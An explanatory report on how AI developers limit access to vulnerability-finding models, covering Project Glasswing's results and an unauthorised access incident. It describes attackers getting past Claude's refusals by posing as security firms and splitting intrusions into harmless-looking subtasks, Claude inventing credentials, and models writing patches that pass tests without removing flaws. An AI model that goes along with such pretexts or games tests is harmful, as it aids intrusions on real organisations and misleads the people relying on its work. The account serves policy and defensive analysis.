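# Limiting access to AI models that find software vulnerabilities, and the coordination this requires

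## How access to a vulnerability-finding model is limited

Some AI models can read a program, find its security flaws and write code that exploits them. By 2026 the strongest of them did this better than all but the best human experts. The companies that develop these models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, therefore limit who may use this ability and for which tasks, and governments have begun to do the same. An access limit is any rule or mechanism that restricts use in this way, from keeping a model off the market to cutting off a single answer to a single user.

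No developer fully controls access to its model, because customers often reach it through contractors, cloud services and products that other companies run. Rival developers also sell similar models or publish them for anyone to download. How well a developer's limits work therefore depends partly on what these other companies do.

### Flaws, exploits and why testers need both

Take an online shop whose customers can look up their past orders. The address of the page ends in the order number, say 1042. A customer who changes this to 1043 sees a stranger's order, with name and home address, because the programmer forgot to check whose order it was. That mistake is a vulnerability: a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not allow. A short script that runs through every order number and saves the addresses is an exploit, meaning code or a sequence of steps that uses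 the vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. If the company that wrote the shop software does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, since the maker has had zero days to repair it. (Some counts keep the word for flaws that attackers were already using when they became public.)

Now suppose the shop hires a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission to find the weak points. The tester writes the same script. A working demonstration gives defenders evidence that a flaw matters and helps them decide what to fix first, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a study of the economics of bug-finding. So the thief and the tester ask a model for the same thing. This is what dual use means in security, and it causes most of the trouble with access limits.

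Pesoli and colleagues also warn against counting every "bug" as equal. A chain of exploits that reliably takes over a well-defended phone is worth far more than a model's suspicion that a flaw exists. In 2024, one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for unknown iPhone flaws that would allow such a takeover. Developers worry most about models that can both spot a possible flaw and turn it into a working attack.

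### The points at which a limit can act

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it could discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without human direction. A Critical rating does not determine whether a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level, with stronger safeguards; in April 2026, Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The release decision matters most when a developer considers publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer gives up nearly every control described below.

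Developers can also control a model that stays on company servers by training it to refuse harmful requests while still helping with study and defence. OpenAI adjusts these refusals by user, so Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This control is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

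A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests and answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a classifier's output as a type of harm and a level of confidence. If the confidence is above some threshold, the system blocks the request or flags it for review. The threshold is hard to set because a tester's script and a thief's are also hard for a classifier to tell apart.

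Account checks let a provider consider who is asking for access. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI ties approval for loosened cyber access to a particular person or service, project, model and product, so knowing the restricted model's name is not enough to use it. The account usually belongs to an organisation, which a contract can bind. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for verified security professionals, a firm approved to work on its own systems needs further approval for each service it sells to clients, and a company officer must sign off on it. A firm that serves clients without this approval can be removed from the programme.

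Finally, providers can log requests and answers. Logs rarely stop a request as it is made, but investigators can use them to find patterns that no single message shows. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigators' work.

Developers stack these controls because each one leaks. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee to prevent cyber misuse without severely hurting defensive work.

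### One request and the companies it passes through

Suppose the web shop's tester works for a small testing firm and asks a security product to find out whether one customer can read another's orders, and to write a script that proves it. The product's maker has no model of its own. It rents Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model whose filters block much security work, through Amazon Bedrock, a service from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) that hosts other companies' models. Whether or not the request succeeds, the product's maker, AWS and Anthropic know very different things about it.

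| Company | Who the tester is | Why the tester asks | The text | How it can stop the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product maker | Name and email from the login | The tester's word, or the shop's written permission if the maker asks for it | All of it | Refuse the request or close the login |
| AWS, the host | The product maker's account | Only what the text states | Keeps all of it for up to 30 days; staff may read what a classifier flags | Suspend the product maker's access |
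| Anthropic, the developer | No name, unless the firm has applied to Anthropic itself | Nothing about this job | Receives none of it from AWS | Refusals trained into the model, and conditions it sets for AWS |

Only the product maker can judge the job, because it can ask for the shop's permission and compare each step with what the shop agreed to. OpenAI advises builders of such products to check every sensitive action a model proposes this way, deny unauthorised ones, hold doubtful ones for a person to review, and stop altogether if no review is available. OpenAI's approval of a customer covers access to the model but does not settle which systems the customer may attack.

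The product forwards the tester's request under its maker's account, without the tester's name. Products that call OpenAI directly can attach a partial substitute called a safety identifier, a code unique to each user. The product makes this code by scrambling the user's username or email address, so that OpenAI does not learn who the person is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes but does not require them. Relay services can also pass them on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how the company's gateway, which sits between products and developers, sends them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

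The code that identifies each user lets OpenAI tell when one person sent all the suspicious requests and, after human review and warnings, suspend only that person. Without it, OpenAI may suspend the product maker's entire organisation, including honest testers. For an individual suspension to work, the product maker also has to stop the suspended user from opening a new account, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* points out.

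The host's role varies by model and has changed within months. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and possible human review. With every earlier model on Bedrock, the text had stayed inside AWS. AWS no longer shares Fable 5 prompts and answers with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS staff carry it out. If AWS detects a likely violation, it may email the account holder to ask about it, and may suspend the account if the holder does not reply. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, so nobody could later reconstruct what the tester asked unless the product maker has its own records.

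On Microsoft Foundry, a competing host, the roles are almost reversed, with Microsoft handling sign-in and access rules and Anthropic running the model and processing the text. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards there can flag content for Anthropic's safety team, even when the customer picks the option that Microsoft labels as hosted on its own cloud. So whether Anthropic's reviewers could read what the tester writes depends on which cloud the product maker chose.

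Some customers also arrange zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no text. Banks and security firms have good reason to want this, because a log of their weak points would be valuable to an attacker. OpenAI partly makes up for the missing records by blocking individual suspicious requests from these customers, sometimes partway through an answer.

### What a stated purpose is worth

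Beyond the product maker, the only evidence of the tester's purpose is what the text states. A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 showed how weak this evidence can be.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an intrusion campaign that the company detected in September of that year. The attackers ran it on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having a model write and run software. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

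Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. They also built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the overall plan was kept in the attackers' framework, so neither the model nor a filter on single requests could take it into account.

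Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence the company described, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up, including credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

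These numbers come from Anthropic's reading of its own records, which outsiders have little means of checking. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that independent analysts thought the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the novelty was in the orchestration and volume. Whatever the exact percentage, the attackers told Claude what an honest tester would have told it, so reading that claim more carefully could not have distinguished them from honest testers. The sustained pattern of activity eventually triggered detection, after the group had already broken into at least one target. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

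Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. Anthropic now asks an established penetration-testing firm that wants access for offensive work to provide evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or recent credit for a published vulnerability. This makes it much harder to pose as a security firm, but it does not show that the firm has permission to attack a particular target. Someone who steals an approved firm's login may also gain its access.

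### Sorting defenders in advance

The idea of sorting users before they make any request predates the espionage case. In May 2025, *Asymmetry by Design* proposed a detailed scheme of tiered access for defenders. Developers were already restricting some cyber abilities, for example with safeguards against writing malware, but the proposal argued that they focused on how an ability could be misused and seldom asked which defenders could safely use it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall in *Beyond Glasswing* that they and their co-authors coined the term "differential access" in that proposal, meaning shaping access to AI with cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

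The proposal matches the degree of restriction to the strength of the model:

- For modest abilities it recommends promoting access, even publishing the model. Where open models already offer as much, wide use by defenders is worth more than a restriction.
- For medium and higher risks it recommends managing access through identity checks and finer control over what each user can do. Advanced abilities then reach capable defenders without reaching everyone.
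- For the most dangerous abilities, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state's hackers, it recommends denying access by default and admitting a select few.

Even the strictest version of the proposal gives some defenders access to the model. Without access, they would be unprepared if an adversary stole or built an equally capable model. The proposal's term for this is an "offensive overhang."

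The proposal sketches three tiers of users within managed access. Tier 1 holds what it calls keystone defenders, such as the makers of operating systems and security products. They would get the full model with minimal safeguards because they have the skill to use it and the security to keep others out. An attack on them would also spread to everyone who relies on their software. Tier 2 holds smaller security vendors, start-ups and researchers. They could have the model write an exploit that proves a flaw, but could not get a detailed plan of attack on a named target. Their access is more limited because there are too many of them to vet easily, their own security tends to be weaker, and an attack on any one of them does less damage. Tier 3 is the default for everyone who has not qualified for more access, and its safeguards against dual-use requests stay on.

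This was only a proposal, and it acknowledges a serious drawback. Tiered access can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, leaving a water utility or a hospital, already an easy target, further behind. As a remedy, it suggests favouring suppliers whose work protects many others. Anthropic's first restricted release of Mythos Preview took much the same approach, and Ee and Kraprayoon observe that its partners included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, the kind of organisation they had in mind. They are less satisfied with what comes after restriction. In their view, it gives defenders a head start, but the time is wasted unless someone turns the models into tools that hospitals and utilities can run.

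### Every route, and every rival

A limit on access has to apply to every route to the restricted model. An attacker who fails Anthropic's identity check can look for a contractor with a valid login, a product that doesn't check its users, or a host that keeps no records. Developers sometimes respond by restricting access through routes they cannot supervise. For example, Anthropic restricts its verification programme on Bedrock because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme requires by default.

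Limiting access to a model is less effective when an equally able model is available elsewhere. The limit denies attackers only the difference in capability between this model and whatever they could get anyway. As other models catch up, that difference shrinks towards zero, while honest testers still face blocked requests and paperwork. In June 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that downloadable models usually lag the leading ones by about eight months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China will have comparable cyber models within a year, if it doesn't already. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a limit should be treated as a delay of some months, and that its value depends on how many flaws defenders repair in that time.

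Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Strict identity checks and long-lived logs on every route give customers a reason to prefer a developer that asks for less, and *Asymmetry by Design* warned in 2025 that competing companies would have a commercial incentive to loosen their requirements. Developers also don't see what happens at other companies. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts this narrow view of threats among the main weaknesses of programmes that developers run alone. Anthropic notified the authorities and industry partners about the 2025 espionage campaign, but it could tell them only what the group had done with Claude.

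## Project Glasswing: access for selected defenders and its results

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. The company expected other developers to have similar models soon, and feared that some would release them without protection against misuse. In the meantime, the makers of important software could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own products. Finding the flaws turned out to be much easier than fixing them.

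### Members, terms and exclusions

Anthropic chose the project's members itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners. Besides Anthropic itself, they were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Nearly all of them make software or equipment that other organisations depend on. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, but Anthropic did not publish their names.

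Members could use Mythos Preview on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and servers, and run penetration tests. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to distinguish such work from an attack, so the programme relied mainly on its choice of members to prevent misuse.

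Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They could reach the model through four services: Anthropic's own, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. In the same month as this restricted release, unauthorised users also gained access through a contractor's environment. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations to help software maintainers prepare for the model's effects.

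IBM joined on 19 May. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. *Asymmetry by Design* had warned that defenders like these might fall behind under tiered access. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic again did not name them, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that they included the security firm Netskope and the data-management firm Rubrik. In October Anthropic moved the existing members into one tier of a larger verified-access programme.

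That brought the total to roughly 200 organisations after June. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

Independent security researchers were among those who had to wait for access. Many of them earn a living from bug bounties, which software makers pay for valid reports of flaws in their products. These researchers could use only public models, while security teams at Microsoft and Apple searched the same code with a stronger one.

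Firms controlled from China or Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky, could not join Glasswing because of Anthropic's general policy on who can use its services. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies with majority owners there, wherever they operate. The exclusion also affects people in other countries who use Lenovo's laptops and Huawei's network equipment.

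### How able the model was

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, it had linked several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

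A developer picks its best examples, so tests by others are more reliable evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects several. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A year earlier, no model could solve any. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first survey to full takeover. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model. No one was defending the simulated network, so a company with alert security staff might fare better than this result suggests.

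ExploitBench tests a narrower skill, writing working exploits for flaws that the model is given in a controlled environment. It records the share of attack goals that the model achieves. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 38.1. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 21.4. On another benchmark, built from 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

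These results are more about exploiting flaws than finding them. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier went further, saying it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He blamed the press for repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically.

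The evidence that Mythos Preview helps members find more vulnerabilities comes largely from their own experience. Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), states that Mozilla's tests of the model on Firefox 150 led to 271 fixed vulnerabilities, over ten times the number that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148. It also states that Cloudflare, which handles much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. But companies probably also search harder when they get an exciting new model, and these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the model itself. Anthropic also said that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

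If Epoch AI is right, the restricted release mainly denied attackers the ability to turn flaws into attacks, and defenders outside the programme could have found many of their own flaws with a public model.

### What changed at the firms with access

Members usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Outsiders therefore can't count everything members found, so Mosk counted the flaws that became public. Most published flaws receive an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, an international register that records the maker of the affected product, the date and often the finder. The study covers all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk counts thirteen firms as having access, namely the twelve launch partners and IBM.

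Comparing these firms' disclosures before and after April would prove little, because AI tools for finding flaws improved for nearly everyone in 2026. Mosk needed to compare them with firms that went through the same year without Mythos Preview. Large firms outside China would resemble the members most, but some of them may have joined in June, and Anthropic has not said which. Chinese firms could not join at any point. They also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and a similar share of their flaws are memory-handling errors, the kind AI finds most easily. Russian firms were also barred, but the nine in the sample published only ten flaws in the year studied, so including them makes no difference and the comparison is effectively with Chinese firms.

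The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares growth rates. If members' disclosures tripled while Chinese firms' disclosures rose by half, it would credit access with a doubling. The central equation is

log(1 + N) = a + m + β × access

where N is the number of flaws that a firm published in a given month, from October 2025 to September 2026. The term a gives each firm its own usual level, and m absorbs whatever changed for all firms in that month. Access is 1 for members once they had the model and 0 for everyone else. (Adding 1 to N keeps months with no flaws in the calculation.)

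Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which implies that members published about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'. Before the launch, the average member published 29 flaws a month, so this comes to about 36 more per firm each month.

High-impact flaws rose most, by about 150 per cent. The label covers any flaw whose potential damage scores above the median, so it is broader than the "high" and "critical" ratings in Anthropic's announcements. Flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check like the one in the web shop's order page. The model seems to have added more than trivial bugs to the register. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which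 suggests that members were not just clearing out old reports.

How much of the rise Mythos Preview caused is less certain. The best evidence that it played a part comes from the firms' own security teams, which had access to the model. Their finds rose from about four a month to 32 at the average member firm, but this accounts for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a more generous count. Reports from outside the firms also roughly tripled, mostly from people with no recorded finds in 2024. Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, though some may have been using other AI tools or paying more attention to famous products.

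Mosk acknowledges that Anthropic's choice of firms is another difficulty, because the members are large American organisations with strong security teams. The method allows for members already being better than Chinese firms at finding flaws, but it assumes that the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Two checks support this assumption. The method finds no effect when the launch date is moved a year earlier, and it still finds almost a doubling after allowing for the members' gradual upward trend since 2024. However, Chinese firms could not use any of the leading American models, and two strong ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came out within two months of the launch, so some of the apparent effect of Mythos Preview could be due to those models.

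A comparison with 26 large firms outside China, such as cybersecurity vendors, chipmakers and banks, avoids part of this problem because those firms could use the other American models. It shows a rise of only about 40 per cent, which is much smaller than the headline figure and statistically weaker. Part of the gap arises because this comparison stops in May, before any of the 26 could have joined. The members' lead over the Chinese firms was also modest in their first two months with access, and it grew later.

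The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. Since 2021 Chinese law has required them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has restricted what anyone may tell foreign organisations. If the authorities had tightened these rules in spring 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the comparison would have overstated the members' rise. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. The Chinese firms are also far smaller. Keeping only the 27 best known lowers the estimated rise to about 90 per cent.

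Only thirteen of the firms compared were members, so a few unusual ones could distort the result. Mosk therefore estimated the effect for each member separately and tested whether the average could be due to chance, and found that it very probably was not. The effect also remained when any single member was left out. The direction of the result seems reliable, but its size depends a good deal on the comparison used.

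To check whether the large number of new findings had slowed repairs, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's maker. It records when it reported each flaw and when the maker shipped a fix, regardless of the maker's other work. Members took no longer to ship fixes than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

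This is reassuring, but it covers only flaws that somebody fixed and published. In May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. The increase Mosk measured is about 470 disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. The two figures cover different groups of organisations, but the gap is so large that there could easily be a long backlog of unpublished flaws.

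### Outside researchers and attackers

When a company uses a strong model to find flaws in its own software, outside researchers earn less from looking for the same flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After Glasswing launched, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that background. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws as that group in other companies' code outside China, and were no more likely to stop working. Glasswing may therefore also have benefited firms that never had the model, because skilled researchers turned to their software instead.

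The fall is small, at about one fewer flaw per person every two years among the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on members' code. Part of it may have been under way already. Researchers sampled because they had a productive year tend to slow down afterwards, and credits for flaws in members' code were already drifting down somewhat from early 2025. Credits also count only what researchers found, and don't measure how long they searched or what they earned.

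More disclosures can also help attackers, because each one reveals a weakness that some users have not yet repaired. Mosk checked the flaws against two catalogues of known attacks, one kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the other by the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of members' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the drop was in zero-days, here meaning only flaws already under attack when they became public.

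The number of exploited flaws did not change. Attackers still used about six or seven of the thirteen firms' new flaws each month within three months of publication. The share fell because members published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Mosk says this and treats the decline as suggestive.

The figures show that attackers made no visible use of the additional flaws in the first few months, even though working exploit code for members' flaws became public roughly in step with disclosures and gave them more to choose from. But because exploitation is rare, the counts can rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a moderate rise. The comparison with China rests on particularly little data. Only eight Chinese flaws in the sample had known attacks within three months, compared with 59 of the members' flaws, partly because attacks on Chinese products come to light much later. Measured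 against the 26 large firms outside China, the three-month fall is statistically significant, but the one-month fall is not.

If Glasswing let defenders find flaws before attackers could, zero-day attacks on members' products should eventually become less frequent. They had not by September, but attackers had probably prepared before the launch most of the attacks seen between April and September. There were also only about four attacks a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect so soon.

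Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the patches. A hospital that waits a year to install a patch gets no benefit from the flaw's discovery in that time, and is at greater risk if the patch shows attackers where to look. The study therefore measures how quickly software makers found and fixed flaws, not how much safer the software in use became.

### The repair backlog in open-source software

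Large companies can assign staff to repair their products, but open-source software often depends on a few volunteers, even when banks and governments use it. Anthropic scanned open-source software itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and publishes the results on a dashboard. Open source is therefore the only part of Glasswing where outsiders can follow flaws from discovery to repair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, points out that the dashboard omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

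The model first produces a candidate, which may be only a crash or a guess that a flaw exists. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the project's maintainer, who must confirm it and then write, test and release a patch. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for every candidate.

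The first column below combines the May progress report with the dashboard's wording from the same day, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. The second column gives the figures that Anthropic (2026) published in its November update.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
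| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog of unpatched reports tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's reports grew by about 650 a month and patches by about 100. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived. This estimate is crude because some reports are wrong, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and patches always lag reports. Still, in June Anthropic expected rivals to reach the same level within six to twelve months.

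Delays begin before maintainers receive a report. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of these. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Roughly 28,000 other candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported.

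Critics have cited lower figures for repairs. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported for Infosecurity Magazine on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. These numbers come from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list that accompanies the dashboard's summary counts. Anthropic first lists each finding in the ledger as a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint computed from the finding's details. The hash keeps the details secret but lets anyone check later that Anthropic did not alter them.

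The ledger and the dashboard both show about 5,085 reports but differ on the number of fixes, most likely because the ledger lags behind. Anthropic's dashboard counts a patch once the company knows that the maintainer has released it, whereas the ledger shows which flaw an entry refers to only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks later. The higher figure of 629 fixes is probably closer to the truth. By either count, most reported flaws had no known fix seven months after the launch.

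VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because most of those findings are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen. VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry counts as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

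Other parts of the criticism hold up. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two of them. A flaw that nobody has attacked may still be worth fixing, since the purpose of giving defenders early access is to let them fix flaws before attackers use them. But these figures are modest compared with the April announcement, and most of the claims about what partners found in their own products remain impossible to check. Schneier had already complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while repairs are slow, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

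VulnCheck also objects that Glasswing shifts the work of checking findings onto maintainers, and the dashboard supports this objection. Anthropic advertises a true positive rate of 94.2 per cent, which is the share of the candidates reviewed by outside firms that those firms judged to be real bugs. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports. Of the 34 with published results, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity; nine still awaited a verdict. One project cannot represent all 680, but curl's results show checking work for maintainers that the 94.2 per cent rate does not measure.

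The shortage of people to check findings had been clear for months. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that by October the models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic responded with a free scanner that sends findings directly to projects that sign up. This shortens Anthropic's review queue, but maintainers still have to decide which findings are real.

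AI might eventually clear the backlog it created, since models can also write patches. In June Anthropic said that many members were already using Mythos Preview for this. But two other models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did poorly in an early test described in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked them to repair six serious and complicated flaws, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the rest of the program working as before. Few patches passed. The models often blocked one line of attack and left others open, or wrote code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases are weak evidence of how models handle routine bugs, and newer models may do better. For now, though, overworked maintainers still have to review AI-written patches carefully.

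Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws for a single release. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that ran on a public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. In May Anthropic attributed much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually had to wait for volunteers. This also explains why Mosk finds no slowdown at large vendors while maintainers complain of being overwhelmed. The head start helped organisations with engineers to spare, but for much of the open-source software they rely on, it has so far produced a long list of flaws to repair.

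Such a list loses value with time, because other models will find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that this is happening more often. Software makers have commonly had 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 if not, and longer for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Reports already past the old deadline get another 30 days. The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed.

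The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, since users can protect themselves once they know about it. It may also push slow companies to act. But when a volunteer maintainer already cannot keep up, the details of an unrepaired flaw may become public sooner. Anthropic says it will include patches with its reports where possible, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Whether maintainers can keep to 30 days will depend heavily on how good those patches are.

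## The April 2026 entry through a contractor's environment

Glasswing's safety depended on limiting who could use Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme, a handful of people outside it reportedly began using the model. One of them was a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used the contractor's legitimate access for something other than the contract work.

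### What Bloomberg saw and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on documentation it had viewed and on one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could reach the model at that point, but the account of what the group had done with it over the previous two weeks depends much more on the source's word.

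Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's article at length. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to swap information about unreleased AI models. The source had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company that had given them contract work. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. To find Mythos Preview, the group also used what it knew about Anthropic's naming habits, some of it from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers.

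According to the source, the group wanted to play with new models, not to do damage. It had tried tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided security work, hoping that Anthropic would not notice. The source also said that the group could use a number of unreleased Anthropic models besides Mythos Preview.

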